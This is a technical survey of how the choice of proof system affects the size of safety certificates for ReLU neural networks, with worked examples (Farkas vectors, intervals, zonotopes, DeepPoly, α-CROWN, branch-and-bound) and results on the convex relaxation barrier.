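# How the choice of proof system affects the size of safety certificates for neural networks

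## What a safety certificate for a neural network is and how its size is measured

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to show that a trained network behaves acceptably on every input in some region. A program that attempts this is called a verifier. When it succeeds, it can produce a certificate, which is a record of its reasoning that a much simpler program, the checker, can use to confirm the result without repeating the search for a proof. How long the certificate must be depends on the network, the property being proved, and the proof system, meaning the format of the certificate and the kinds of reasoning step that the checker accepts in it.

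People want certificates because verifiers can be wrong. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) points out that verifiers have bugs like other software, and that they manipulate large numbers of floating-point equations, where rounding errors can make a conclusion wrong. Anyone can check a report of an unsafe input by running the network on that input, but a report that no unsafe input exists comes with no input to test. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues, 2026) found an error of this second kind in an open-source verifier, which could report "no violation" when a violating input existed.

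### Networks and verification queries

*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) defines a layer as a weight matrix A, a bias vector b and an activation function f, which together turn an input vector x into f(Ax + b). A network is a chain of layers. In a ReLU network, every activation function is either the identity or the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), applied to each coordinate. A ReLU neuron's phase is active when it passes its input on and inactive when it outputs zero. Once the phases of all neurons are fixed, the network is a linear function plus a constant. Verification is difficult because of unstable neurons, whose phase changes somewhere in the input region.

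Bollig's first example is a network that computes the maximum of two numbers:

max(x_1, x_2) = ReLU(x_1 − x_2) + ReLU(x_2) − ReLU(−x_2)

The last two terms always add up to x_2, because one of them is zero and the other equals x_2. The same trick appears several times below. The weights and biases are rational numbers, written in binary as numerator and denominator, so a network has a definite length in bits. "Polynomial" always means polynomial in that length.

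A verification query consists of a network, an input region and an output condition that describes a violation. The property holds if no input in the region meets the condition. The region and the condition are usually lists of linear inequalities that must all hold. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, an airborne collision avoidance system. One property says that if an intruding aircraft is at least 55,947.691 feet away and flies at no more than 60 feet per second, while the system's own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more, then the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500. In the corresponding query, those three inequalities are part of the region's definition, and the violation is a score above 1,500. For an image classifier, the region may be a small box around one picture, and the violation is that a wrong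 class scores at least as high as the right one. This gives one query for each wrong class.

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) describes the two standard formats that tools use to exchange queries. ONNX holds the weights, and VNN-LIB holds the constraints on inputs and outputs. The results are reported in terms from satisfiability solving. SAT means that an input violating the safety property exists, and UNSAT means that no such input exists, so the property holds.

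### Why a safe answer is harder to document than an unsafe one

An input that violates the property is enough to show that the property fails. Katz and colleagues argued that verification belongs to NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short evidence that a program can check in polynomial time, because one can guess a violating input and run the network on it. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, noticed that this argument does not bound the length of the guess. Inputs are real numbers, which can take arbitrarily many digits to write down. They repair the argument by guessing the phases of the neurons instead. With the phases fixed, every neuron contributes only linear equations and inequalities, so the query becomes a linear program, which standard algorithms solve in polynomial time. A linear program with rational coefficients that has an optimal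 solution also has one of polynomial length, so if a violating input exists, there is also one of polynomial length.

The repaired argument also implies that verification takes polynomial time if the number k of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed limit, because a program can try all 2^k combinations of phases.

Without such a limit the problem is NP-complete, as hard as anything in NP. Katz and colleagues gave a proof of this too, by translating Boolean formulas into networks, and it also had a gap. They needed a small piece of network that forces an input to lie near 0 or near 1, and Sälzer and Lange found that their piece lets other values through. The corrected construction is short enough to give in full. Take a formula with n variables and m clauses, each clause an "or" of three literals (a literal is a variable or its negation). For clause j let s_j(x) be the sum of its three literals,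 where a plain variable contributes x_i and a negated one contributes 1 − x_i. On the box where every x_i lies between 0 and 1, consider the network

N(x) = Σ_i [ReLU(1/2 − x_i) + ReLU(x_i − 1/2)] − Σ_j ReLU(1 − s_j(x))

Each bracketed term is the distance from x_i to 1/2, which is at most 1/2 and equals 1/2 only when x_i is 0 or 1. Each term of the second sum subtracts a positive amount unless the literals of its clause add up to at least 1. The output therefore equals n/2 at satisfying assignments and is below n/2 everywhere else. One hidden layer with 2n + m ReLU neurons is enough to compute it.

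The construction matters more for certificates when the formula has no satisfying assignment. The property "the output stays below n/2" is then true, and any certificate for it also proves that the formula is unsatisfiable. The difficulty of refuting such formulas therefore already arises when certifying networks with a single hidden layer.

These networks are shallow and take many inputs, but verification is also hard in the worst case for narrow networks with few inputs. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) treats ReLU networks with a single input between 0 and 1 and at most four neurons in each layer. Deciding whether the output of such a network is zero anywhere is NP-complete, and deciding whether it is at least 1/2 everywhere is coNP-complete. The class coNP is the counterpart of NP in which "no" answers, rather than "yes" answers, have short evidence. *Iterated Narrow Networks*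 (2026) also proves coNP-completeness for networks of width four, and identifies this "for every input" problem as the one that complete verifiers, which can in principle prove every true property, have to solve.

### Proof systems, simulation and separation

The general theory of certificate length is older than neural network verification. Cook and Reckhow (1979), in *The Relative Efficiency of Propositional Proof Systems*, asked how the length of the shortest proof of a tautology (a propositional formula that is true under every assignment) depends on the length of the formula, and compared proof systems by this measure. Sokolov (2021), in *A Few Words About the Proof Complexity*, states a definition that covers all such systems, for an arbitrary set L of true claims. A proof system for L is a polynomial-time program that takes a claim and a string and outputs yes or no. For every claim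 in L, the program must output yes on some string (completeness), and for a claim outside L, it must never output yes (soundness). Complexity is measured by the length of the string.

For neural networks, L is the set of queries without a violating input, the string is the certificate and the program is the checker. The definition does not restrict what the string contains. It measures the checker's time against the combined length of the query and the certificate, so a certificate can be exponentially long if the checker is fast enough relative to that length. A list of all phase combinations, with a refutation of each, can therefore be a certificate in a valid proof system.

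The definition is too strict for verification practice in one respect, because several formats that verifiers use cannot express a proof for every safe query. We still call these formats proof systems, but reserve "complete" for those that can. When an incomplete system has no certificate for a safe query, we can treat the certificate size as infinite.

*Complexity of Propositional Proofs* calls a proof system polynomially bounded if every true claim has a proof of at most polynomial length. Such a system exists for safe queries if and only if NP = coNP. If it exists, one can guess a certificate and run the checker, which puts the safe queries in NP. Since they are coNP-complete, every other problem in coNP is then in NP too, and the two classes are equal. Conversely, if NP = coNP, safe queries have a guess-and-check procedure with polynomial-length guesses, and that procedure is a polynomially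 bounded proof system. Krajíček (2019), in *The Cook-Reckhow definition*, credits Cook and Reckhow with this equivalence for tautologies. Isac and colleagues conclude that finding polynomial certificates for all safe neural network queries would amount to proving NP = coNP, a major open problem, and may be impossible.

Nobody has proved that the classes differ, so a proof system with short certificates for every query may still exist. Researchers do prove lower bounds for particular systems. Sokolov describes "Cook's program", the plan to prove such bounds for stronger and stronger systems until the techniques suffice for all of them. For anyone who wants to certify actual networks, it is more useful to know which families of networks have short certificates in which system than to know the worst case over all queries.

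One proof system simulates another if it proves everything the other does with certificates that are at most polynomially longer. (Proof complexity often also requires an efficient translation between the certificates.) For example, a format that permits splitting into cases simulates the same format without splits, because a proof may use just one case. A separation is a family of true claims, usually one for each n, that have short certificates in one system and only much longer ones in another. A family is needed because a single claim has a certificate of some fixed length in any complete system, and growth can't be measured from one length. Two systems can be separated in both directions, and then neither is always the better choice.

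Certificate size here refers to the shortest certificate that exists, and the time needed to find it is a separate quantity. If every successful run of a verifier can be transcribed into a certificate not much longer than the run, then the run must take at least about as long as the shortest certificate. But a short certificate does not guarantee a fast search, since a query may have a one-page certificate that no known method finds quickly. The size of a certificate produced by a tool is therefore only an upper bound on the shortest size, and may reflect an unlucky order of splits more than any property of the query.

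The exact unit of certificate size is the bit, but in practice people count leaves (cases closed without further splits), lemmas or stored vectors. The choice of unit makes little difference to whether growth is polynomial or exponential, provided each item has polynomial length. For linear contradictions, linear programming theory guarantees that an item of polynomial length exists. The choice matters more for disk space, since one leaf for a network with 300 neurons may include a vector with hundreds of entries.

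### Farkas' lemma and a network with two neurons

Much of the evidence in these certificates consists of linear contradictions, and Farkas' lemma provides a standard way to record one. In its textbook form it concerns a system of linear inequalities Ax ≤ b. The system has no solution exactly when there are multipliers y, one for each inequality, such that

y ≥ 0, yᵀA = 0 and yᵀb < 0

A checker can verify this by multiplying each inequality by its number and adding the results. The variables cancel, leaving the false claim that zero is at most a negative number. The multipliers y for the inequalities must be nonnegative, because a negative multiplier would reverse the inequality, but equations can have multipliers of either sign. The list of multipliers is called a Farkas vector.

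Isac and colleagues use a version suited to the simplex algorithm, a classical method for linear programs. The constraints are equations AV = 0 together with a lower and an upper bound for every variable in V. A vector w, with one entry per equation, combines the equations into a single one, wᵀAV = 0. The checker computes the largest value the left side can take within the bounds, using a variable's upper bound where its coefficient is positive and its lower bound where it is negative. If this value is below zero, the equation cannot hold. Because the checker chooses each bound by sign, the entries of w can have any sign, and the textbook condition y ≥ 0 is not needed.

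Their worked example has two inputs and two ReLU neurons in a row:

b_1 = x_1 − x_2, f_1 = ReLU(b_1), b_2 = −2f_1, f_2 = ReLU(b_2), y = f_2

The region is x_1 between 2 and 3 and x_2 between −1 and 1. The violation is an output y between 0.25 and 0.5. The certificate starts with a split on the first neuron.

If the first neuron is inactive, b_1 is at most 0. The vector [−1, 0, 0] selects the first equation with its sign reversed, −x_1 + x_2 + b_1 = 0. Its left side is at most −2 + 1 + 0 = −1, so the equation cannot hold and this case is impossible.

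If the first neuron is active, f_1 = b_1 joins the equations, and a second split follows. With the second neuron inactive, f_2 is 0, while a violation requires f_2 = y ≥ 0.25. The two bounds clash directly, and the leaf needs to store only the name of the variable. With the second neuron active, f_2 = b_2 and b_2 ≥ 0, and there are five equations:

1. x_1 − x_2 − b_1 = 0
2. −b_2 − 2f_1 = 0
3. f_2 − y = 0
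4. b_1 − f_1 = 0
5. b_2 − f_2 = 0

The stored vector is [−2, 1, 0, −2, 0]. Minus two times equation 1, plus equation 2, minus two times equation 4 gives −2x_1 + 2x_2 − b_2 = 0, because b_1 and f_1 cancel. The left side is at most −4 + 2 − 0 = −2, so it cannot equal 0, and this contradiction closes the last case. The certificate has three leaves.

Isac and colleagues also list bounds on the inner variables, including b_1 ≤ 0.5. The calculation above does not use this bound. On this region b_1 ranges from 1 to 4, so the bound directly contradicts equation 1 and would close the query before any split.

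Splitting only on the second neuron reduces the tree from three leaves to two. The inactive case closes as before. In the active case, equations 2, 3 and 5 apply and add up to −2f_1 − y = 0. Since f_1 is never negative and y is at least 0.25, the left side is at most −0.25 and cannot equal 0. This contradiction uses neither the input region nor the phase of the first neuron, because the second neuron receives −2 times a number that is never negative and so outputs 0 on every input. Both trees are valid certificates in the same proof system and differ only in the order of their splits.

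### Four kinds of certificate

Not all verifiers produce trees of this sort. Troxell and colleagues distinguish four kinds of verifier by the mathematical object each uses as evidence. The two-neuron query is small enough to show what each object looks like.

A dual solution certifies safety using a relaxation, a simpler set of constraints that allows every behaviour of the network and some that the network cannot produce. The certificate is a list of multipliers, much like a Farkas vector, which proves that even the relaxation allows no violation. In the example, one first computes that b_2 lies between −8 and −2. The relaxation can then fix f_2 at 0, and the equation f_2 − y = 0 with multiplier 1 completes the proof. The verifier makes a single pass without branching. Such certificates are short when they exist, but none exists if the relaxation is too loose. Interval bound propagation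 and CROWN, a method based on linear bounds, produce certificates of this kind.

A cover of the input region is a finite list of pieces that together contain the region, with a bound on the output for each piece. The trees above are equivalent to covers whose pieces are defined by the phases of the neurons. The pieces can also be made by cutting the input box directly. The size of a cover depends mainly on the number of pieces. The main example of a method that uses covers is α,β-CROWN, which adds splitting to CROWN.

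A refutation of activation patterns treats the phases as Boolean variables and proves that no combination of them is compatible with a violation. If a stands for "the second neuron is active", the two leaves of the shorter tree become the clauses "not a" and "a", which contradict each other. A linear argument justifies each clause. In larger networks, the amount of work depends on how many partial combinations the solver has to examine before it has excluded them all. NeuralSAT works this way.

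A propagated reachable set is a set that contains every possible output, computed layer by layer from the input region. In the example, b_1 and f_1 lie in [1, 4], b_2 lies in [−8, −2], and f_2 and y are 0. The only possible output, 0, is outside the interval from 0.25 to 0.5. The part of this certificate that can grow is the description of the set. The tools nnenum and NNV use this approach.

Troxell and colleagues add that several verifiers combine these objects. α,β-CROWN computes a dual solution for each piece of a cover, and nnenum splits the region while it propagates sets. The classification is therefore only a starting point for studying certificate size. Calling a certificate a "cover of the input region" does not fully specify the proof system, because the length of a cover depends on which splits the format permits and which relaxation is used to prove each piece safe.

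### The paired network

A comparison of proof systems needs a family of queries that grows with n and whose correct answer is beyond doubt. The paired network is such a family. It is an illustration and not a trained model, and its only merit is that one can work out its certificates by hand. It has inputs x_1 to x_n, each between −1 and 1. For each input let

d_i = x_i − ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

The output is d_1 + … + d_n, and the property is that the output stays below 1/2. A violation is an input whose output is at least 1/2.

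The true output is always 0 because every d_i is 0. If x_i is at least 0, then ReLU(x_i) = x_i and ReLU(−x_i) = 0, so d_i = x_i − x_i + 0 = 0. If x_i is negative, then ReLU(x_i) = 0 and ReLU(−x_i) = −x_i, so d_i = x_i − 0 − x_i = 0. This is equivalent to the identity x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which Bollig's maximum network also uses. Sälzer and Lange use it to replace an identity neuron with two ReLU neurons, and Katz and colleagues use it in a small network whose output always equals its input. The threshold of 1/2 is arbitrary, but it is far enough from the true output that the difficulty of the query does not come from rounding.

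One detail remains before this is a ReLU network in the usual layered form. The formula for d_i contains x_i itself, and a hidden layer made only of ReLU neurons does not hand its inputs on unchanged. But x_i + 1 is never negative on the region, so x_i = ReLU(x_i + 1) − 1. The network then has one hidden layer of 3n neurons and an output bias of −n. The n neurons that carry the inputs through are active everywhere on the region, and the other 2n are unstable. (Passing x_i through as ReLU(x_i) − ReLU(−x_i) would also be correct, but then all the output weights would cancel and nothing would be left to prove.)

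A person can prove the property with two short cases for each input, 2n in all, and one addition at the end. Because the pairs are independent, the whole network has 2^n combinations of phases, ignoring points where some x_i is zero. A proof system that can settle each pair separately and then add the results may match the human proof. Troxell and colleagues include similar constructions in their benchmark, with two unstable neurons that share one input quantity and whose difference is never negative. They note that a relaxation that treats the two neurons independently may still give a negative lower bound for that difference.

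## One-pass certificates: abstract interpretation and linear bounds

The simplest certificates come from verifiers that never split a query into cases. Such a verifier goes through the network layer by layer and computes a region that contains every value the neurons can take. This is a form of abstract interpretation, a technique from program analysis that runs a program on sets of inputs instead of single ones. The sets must have a shape that a computer can store in little memory, so the verifier usually has to replace the true set with a larger one. A violation in the larger set doesn't prove that the network is unsafe, because the network may never produce that value.

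The methods below differ mainly in the shape of the region. Let N be the number of neurons and k the number of unstable ones, and let l and u be the lower and upper bounds on a neuron's input (its value before the ReLU). For the paired network, let a_i = ReLU(x_i) and b_i = ReLU(−x_i). The output is then the sum of x_i − a_i + b_i over all i, and every unstable neuron has l = −1 and u = 1. A certificate must show that the output stays below 1/2.

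### Intervals

Interval bound propagation keeps two numbers per neuron, a lower and an upper bound. To bound a weighted sum from above, it uses the upper bound of each input with a positive weight and the lower bound of each input with a negative weight. A ReLU turns the interval [l, u] into [ReLU(l), ReLU(u)].

In the paired network, x_i lies in [−1, 1], and a_i and b_i lie in [0, 1]. Interval arithmetic therefore bounds each term by 1 − 0 + 1 = 2 and the output by 2n. (The neurons that carry the inputs through have the range [0, 2], which becomes [−1, 1] again once the bias is subtracted.) For a term to reach 2, x_i would have to be 1 in the first part of the term and −1 in the last. Interval arithmetic allows this because it does not track how quantities are related. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives a smaller example, a network that adds x and −x.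 Its output is always 0, but for x between 0 and 1 the interval calculation returns [−1, 1].

A written certificate would contain 2N numbers, but the checker does not need one because it can recompute all the intervals in one pass, using roughly as much computation as running the network twice. The empty string is therefore a valid certificate, under the general definition of a proof system, for every query that intervals can settle.

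### Zonotopes

Zonotopes keep some of the relations between neurons that intervals lose. A zonotope represents each neuron's value as a constant plus a weighted sum of noise symbols, which are unknowns between −1 and 1. Two neurons can share a symbol, and shared symbols cancel when the network subtracts one neuron from the other. Weighted sums are exact in this representation, so only unstable ReLU neurons introduce error.

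Singh, Gehr and colleagues, in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*, built the verifier DeepZ on zonotopes. For an unstable neuron with input z, DeepZ encloses the ReLU between two parallel lines of slope λ = u/(u − l), the choice that makes the enclosed area smallest. The output becomes

λz + μ + μp, with μ = −ul / (2(u − l))

where p is a new noise symbol. With l = −1 and u = 1, the slope is 1/2 and μ is 1/4. If e_i is the noise symbol for the input x_i, the paired network gives

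- x_i = e_i
- a_i = 1/4 + e_i/2 + p_i/4
- b_i = 1/4 − e_i/2 + q_i/4

The constants and e_i cancel in x_i − a_i + b_i, leaving (q_i − p_i)/4. This is at most 1/2, so the output is at most n/2. The remaining error arises because p_i and q_i can vary independently in the zonotope. On every actual input they are equal, since a_i − b_i = x_i.

Each neuron's expression has at most one coefficient per input and one per unstable neuron, so the whole description has at most about N × (inputs + k) numbers, which is quadratic in the size of the network. Again, the checker can recompute all of it from the query.

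DeepZ replaces each coefficient with a small interval and rounds its lower end down and its upper end up, so that floating-point errors can only enlarge the region. A checker can round the same way to keep its numbers short. If it used exact fractions instead, they could grow from layer to layer, since each unstable neuron introduces a new ratio u/(u − l).

### One line above and one line below

A general polyhedron, a region bounded by any number of linear constraints, would be more accurate than a zonotope. But the number of constraints can grow exponentially during the analysis, as Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) explain in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*. Their system, DeepPoly, therefore allows each variable one lower and one upper linear constraint, plus two numbers for its range.

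The restriction costs something at every unstable neuron. The smallest convex region that contains the graph of a ReLU with input z between l and u is a triangle, where a is the neuron's output:

- a ≥ 0
- a ≥ z
- a ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

The triangle has one upper side and two lower sides, and DeepPoly can keep only one of the lower sides. It keeps the one that gives the relaxation the smaller area, which is a ≥ 0 when u ≤ −l and a ≥ z otherwise.

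To bound the output, the verifier writes it as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer, then replaces each neuron by its upper line if the neuron's weight is positive and by its lower line if the weight is negative. This gives a weighted sum of the previous layer, and the verifier repeats the step backwards through the network until only the inputs are left. The maximum of this linear expression over the input box is easy to compute. The values l and u for the hidden neurons come from the same calculation, with each neuron treated in turn as the output. CROWN uses the same kind of bound. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reports that DeepPoly and CROWN produce numerically identical bounds, and that DeepZ and the earlier Fast-Lin also match each other.

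In the paired network, a_i has weight −1, so its lower line a_i ≥ 0 applies. The upper line for b_i is b_i ≤ (1 − x_i)/2. Each term is then at most

x_i − 0 + (1 − x_i)/2 = (1 + x_i)/2

which reaches 1 at x_i = 1. The output bound is n. Here l and u are equally far from zero, so the area rule could as well have picked the other side, a_i ≥ x_i. The bound would then be (1 − x_i)/2, which reaches 1 at x_i = −1, and nothing would improve.

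The result is twice as large as the zonotope bound, although the linear bounds usually do better. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), which introduced CROWN, treats Fast-Lin as a special case and obtains tighter bounds by choosing the slopes adaptively. But the advantage is not guaranteed. For a network that outputs −ReLU(x) with x between −1 and 1, DeepPoly finds the correct upper bound of 0, while the zonotope gives 1/2. If x ranges from −1 to 2, DeepPoly switches to a ≥ z and gives an upper bound of 1, while plain intervals give 0. Each of these formats can therefore certify some queries that another cannot.

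A DeepPoly certificate contains only a fixed number of new values per neuron, since the constraints for the weighted sums repeat the network's weights. The checker recomputes the lines from the bounds l and u and repeats the backward substitutions, one for each neuron whose range it needs. Salman and colleagues note that the total time grows with the square of the number of layers.

### Optimised slopes

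The lower line can be a = αz for any α between 0 and 1, not only a side of the triangle, because αz never exceeds ReLU(z), the larger of 0 and z. The method in *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), now known as α-CROWN, starts with slopes set by a quick rule and improves them by gradient descent to tighten the final bound.

With a free slope for a_i, each term of the paired network is at most

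x_i − αx_i + (1 − x_i)/2 = (1/2 − α)x_i + 1/2

The maximum of each term over the box is |1/2 − α| + 1/2. The best slope is α = 1/2, which removes x_i from the expression and gives 1/2 per term, or n/2 in total. DeepPoly's two candidates, α = 0 and α = 1, are the worst choices.

The certificate now contains k slopes that the checker could not easily compute, or up to about Nk if each intermediate bound has its own set. The checker confirms that every slope lies between 0 and 1, then carries out the backward substitution once with these slopes. A poor slope loosens the bound but never makes it false, so it doesn't matter how the gradient descent ran or whether it converged. A format with free slopes also simulates both DeepZ and DeepPoly, since a proof can set every slope to λ, as DeepZ does, or follow the area rule, as DeepPoly does.

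### The linear program over all triangles

The last step is to keep all three sides of every triangle and use a linear programming solver to find the largest output they allow. The certificate is a list of multipliers, one for each constraint. The checker uses this list like a Farkas vector to confirm the bound without solving the linear program.

For the paired network the proof fits in two lines. Half of a_i ≥ 0 plus half of a_i ≥ x_i gives a_i ≥ x_i/2. Together with b_i ≤ (1 − x_i)/2 this yields

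x_i − a_i + b_i ≤ x_i − x_i/2 + (1 − x_i)/2 = 1/2

The total is n/2 again, and the combined constraint a_i ≥ x_i/2 is the line that the slope optimisation found. Xu and colleagues, citing Salman and colleagues, point out that the slopes act as multipliers in the linear program, so the best slopes give the same bound as the program when both use the same l and u.

No choice of multipliers can prove an upper bound below n/2, because the point where every x_i and a_i is 0 and every b_i is 1/2 satisfies all the triangle inequalities and gives an output of n/2. No actual input produces this point, since ReLU(0) is 0, not 1/2. The method fails even for a single pair, because a bound of exactly 1/2 does not show that the output stays below 1/2.

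A list of multipliers has length proportional to N. In deeper networks, the bounds l and u on the hidden neurons also need proofs, and the tightest version solves two linear programs per neuron. The certificate then contains about 2N lists, so its size is quadratic in N.

### Small certificates and missing proofs

Each of these formats needs at most roughly N² numbers, which are rounded to keep them short. If a property is too hard for a format, no certificate for it exists in that format, not even a longer one. In the paired network, for example, the description of the failed attempt grows in proportion to n, while the bound moves further from the true value of 0.

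More generally, one-pass methods must leave some safe queries unproved unless P = NP. Apart from rounding, each bound can be computed in polynomial time or, with optimised slopes, is no tighter than a bound that can. If such bounds could prove every safe query, safety could be decided in polynomial time. Since deciding safety is coNP-complete, P would then equal NP. This consequence is stronger than the one for certificates in general, where polynomial size for every safe query would imply only NP = coNP.

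Measurements of DeepZ show the same behaviour on trained networks. Singh and colleagues tested a convolutional network with 34,688 hidden neurons on the first 100 images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, letting every pixel change by up to 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. As the allowed change grew, the average running time rose only from 5 to 7 to 17 seconds, but the share of images that DeepZ proved safe fell from 97% to 79% to 37%. Some of the images it could no longer prove safe do have a violation nearby, since a larger region contains more possible violations, but DeepZ's figures don't distinguish these from safe images that it failed to prove safe.

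### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman and colleagues wanted to measure how many proofs the format itself rules out. They described a common framework in which a verifier replaces each nonlinear layer with a convex region and then bounds the output. For ReLU networks the best such region is the triangle, so no method in the framework can give tighter bounds than the linear program over triangles when that program uses the tightest l and u it can derive. They called this limit the convex relaxation barrier.

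Salman and colleagues proved that attaching multipliers to the exact equation a = ReLU(z) leads to the same bound as relaxing the equation first. Certificates that store multipliers are therefore as strong as certificates that store a region, as long as every neuron is treated alone.

Their experiments compared three ways of using the triangles. LP-GREEDY, a fast algorithm by Wong and Kolter, sets all multipliers by a rule in one backward pass. LP-LAST uses LP-GREEDY's bounds for the hidden neurons and solves the linear program exactly only for the output. LP-ALL solves it exactly for every neuron and so reaches the barrier. The computations took more than 22 CPU-years on a 1,000-node cluster.

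In their first experiment, Salman and colleagues measured the share of MNIST test images for which each method failed to prove that the network's answer is correct and stays the same when each pixel changes by at most ε. For comparison, they ran projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that searches for actual violations, and an exact solver that encodes the ReLU phases as integer variables and had a limit of 3,600 seconds. The results below are for a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each, trained in three ways.

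| Training | ε | Attack succeeds, or answer already wrong | Unproved by exact solver | Unproved by LP-ALL | Unproved by LP-GREEDY |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.37% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Against attacks | 0.03 | 4.17% | 5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| Against attacks | 0.1 | 15.86% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| For provable bounds | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

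In the third row, the exact solver proved about 66% of the images safe, while LP-ALL proved only about 38%. At least 27 of every 100 test images were therefore proved safe but have no certificate in any format below the barrier. The true number may be higher because the exact solver ran out of time on some images. Going from LP-GREEDY to LP-ALL certifies about 10 more images in every 100, but takes an enormous amount of extra computation.

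Results are similar at ε = 0.1 for another network, which has one hidden layer of 500 neurons and was also trained against attacks. The exact solver leaves 30.81% unproved, and LP-ALL leaves 60.14%. With a single hidden layer and a box of inputs, even interval arithmetic finds the exact l and u for every hidden neuron, so the whole gap must come from the triangles rather than from loose hidden bounds.

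The second experiment measured the largest ε that each method can certify, on ten images each from MNIST and from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. On MNIST, for networks with ordinary training or training against attacks, the certified values were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the ε at which PGD found a violation. On CIFAR-10 they were 1.5 to 2 times smaller. For a small convolutional network with ordinary training on MNIST, the certified values averaged 0.0150 for LP-GREEDY, 0.0163 for LP-LAST and 0.0189 for LP-ALL, while PGD found violations at an average of 0.0527. This evidence is weaker than the first experiment's because ten images are few and because the true limit may lie well below the ε at which an attack succeeds, a problem that the comparison with an exact solver does not have.

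The gap is much smaller for networks trained for provable bounds (last row of the table). How much a certificate format loses therefore depends heavily on the network, and Salman and colleagues say that the barrier need not prevent training networks that are easy to certify.

### Which methods get past the barrier

Intervals, DeepZ, Fast-Lin, DeepPoly, CROWN and α-CROWN all stay below the barrier. Xu and colleagues report that α-CROWN can give tighter bounds than a linear program, but they compare it with a program whose hidden bounds l and u are fixed in advance, as in LP-LAST. α-CROWN improves these bounds along with the output bound, which a linear program cannot do because the problem stops being linear once l and u are variables. LP-ALL computes the best l and u that triangles allow before it bounds the output, so it remains at least as tight as α-CROWN. In an example that Xu and colleagues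 plot, α-CROWN's bound becomes tighter than the first linear program's, but a new program that uses α-CROWN's improved hidden bounds is slightly tighter still. α-CROWN's practical advantage is speed, as they report that optimising the slopes on a graphics processor is one or two orders of magnitude faster than solving the program.

A method can leave the framework by dividing unstable neurons into cases, or by using constraints that the triangles do not imply. Semidefinite relaxations take the second approach and rewrite each ReLU as a quadratic constraint. They can capture interactions between neurons of the same layer, but Salman and colleagues note that the triangle is tighter when a layer has only one neuron. Relaxations over several neurons at once also go beyond the barrier, though Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024) prove in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network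 Certification* that they remain incomplete.

A method can pass the barrier even while treating one neuron at a time. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) relates a neuron's output to each of its inputs separately, whereas the triangle uses only their weighted sum. The resulting region is smaller, and a fast propagation method based on it verified more than the strongest possible method below the barrier. But the bound for the paired network stays at n/2, because each unstable neuron has only one input and the region reduces to the triangle. The proof requires the relation a_i − b_i = x_i, which makes every term of the output zero. No constraint on a single neuron can express this relation because it involves two neurons.

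## Branch-and-bound certificates: splitting into cases

A verifier whose one-pass bound is too loose can split the query into cases and bound each one separately, a method called branch-and-bound. Each case has fewer unstable neurons than the whole query, or smaller ranges for them, so the relaxation is tighter. In *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020) showed that several earlier verifiers, including Reluplex, are versions of branch-and-bound. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes it as the approach behind most modern verifiers.

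### The loop and the tree it leaves

The verifier keeps a list of open cases, which at first contains only the original query. It then repeats three steps:

1. Take a case from the list and compute a one-pass bound for it. If the bound excludes a violation, close the case.
2. If not, run the network on a suspicious input, such as the point where the relaxation gives the worst output. If this input violates the property, report it and stop.
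3. Otherwise, split the case in two and add both parts to the list.

If no cases remain on the list, the property holds, and the certificate is a binary tree. Each inner node records a split, and each leaf contains a one-pass certificate for its case. The checker confirms that the two parts of each split cover the case above them, then checks every leaf. It does not need the bounds the verifier computed at inner nodes, because those bounds failed to exclude a violation. A binary tree with L leaves has L − 1 inner nodes, so a run that visits S cases produces a certificate with about S/2 leaves.

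An inner node takes only a few bytes, while a leaf may need up to about N² numbers, like any one-pass certificate, so the number of leaves largely determines the size. If the checker can rerun the bounding method itself, as with interval arithmetic or DeepPoly, the leaves can be empty and the certificate is just the list of splits. The checker then has to run one bounding pass per leaf.

### Splitting on phases and splitting the input

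A phase split picks an unstable neuron and creates one case where its input is at least 0 and one where it is at most 0. Once a case fixes every phase, only linear constraints remain, so if the case contains no violation, a Farkas vector can close it. Phase splitting is therefore complete, and a tree for k unstable neurons needs at most 2^k leaves.

This guarantee holds only if the leaf certificates can use the inequalities that the splits introduce. In the earlier query with two neurons in a row, the case where the first neuron is inactive closed because the Farkas vector used b_1 ≤ 0. A bounding method that sets the neuron's output to 0 but ignores this inequality can fail to close a case even when every phase is fixed.

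An input split cuts the box of inputs in two along one coordinate, which narrows the ranges of many neurons at once. The relaxation error shrinks with the boxes, so enough cuts will prove any query whose outputs all stay at least some fixed distance from a violation. Without such a distance, the cutting may never end. For example, x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is always 0, so it never violates the requirement that the output not exceed 0. But if x starts between −1 and 2, repeated halving never cuts exactly at 0, and the relaxation on the box that contains 0 always allows a slightly positive output. A single phase split settles this query by separating the cases x ≥ 0 and x ≤ 0.

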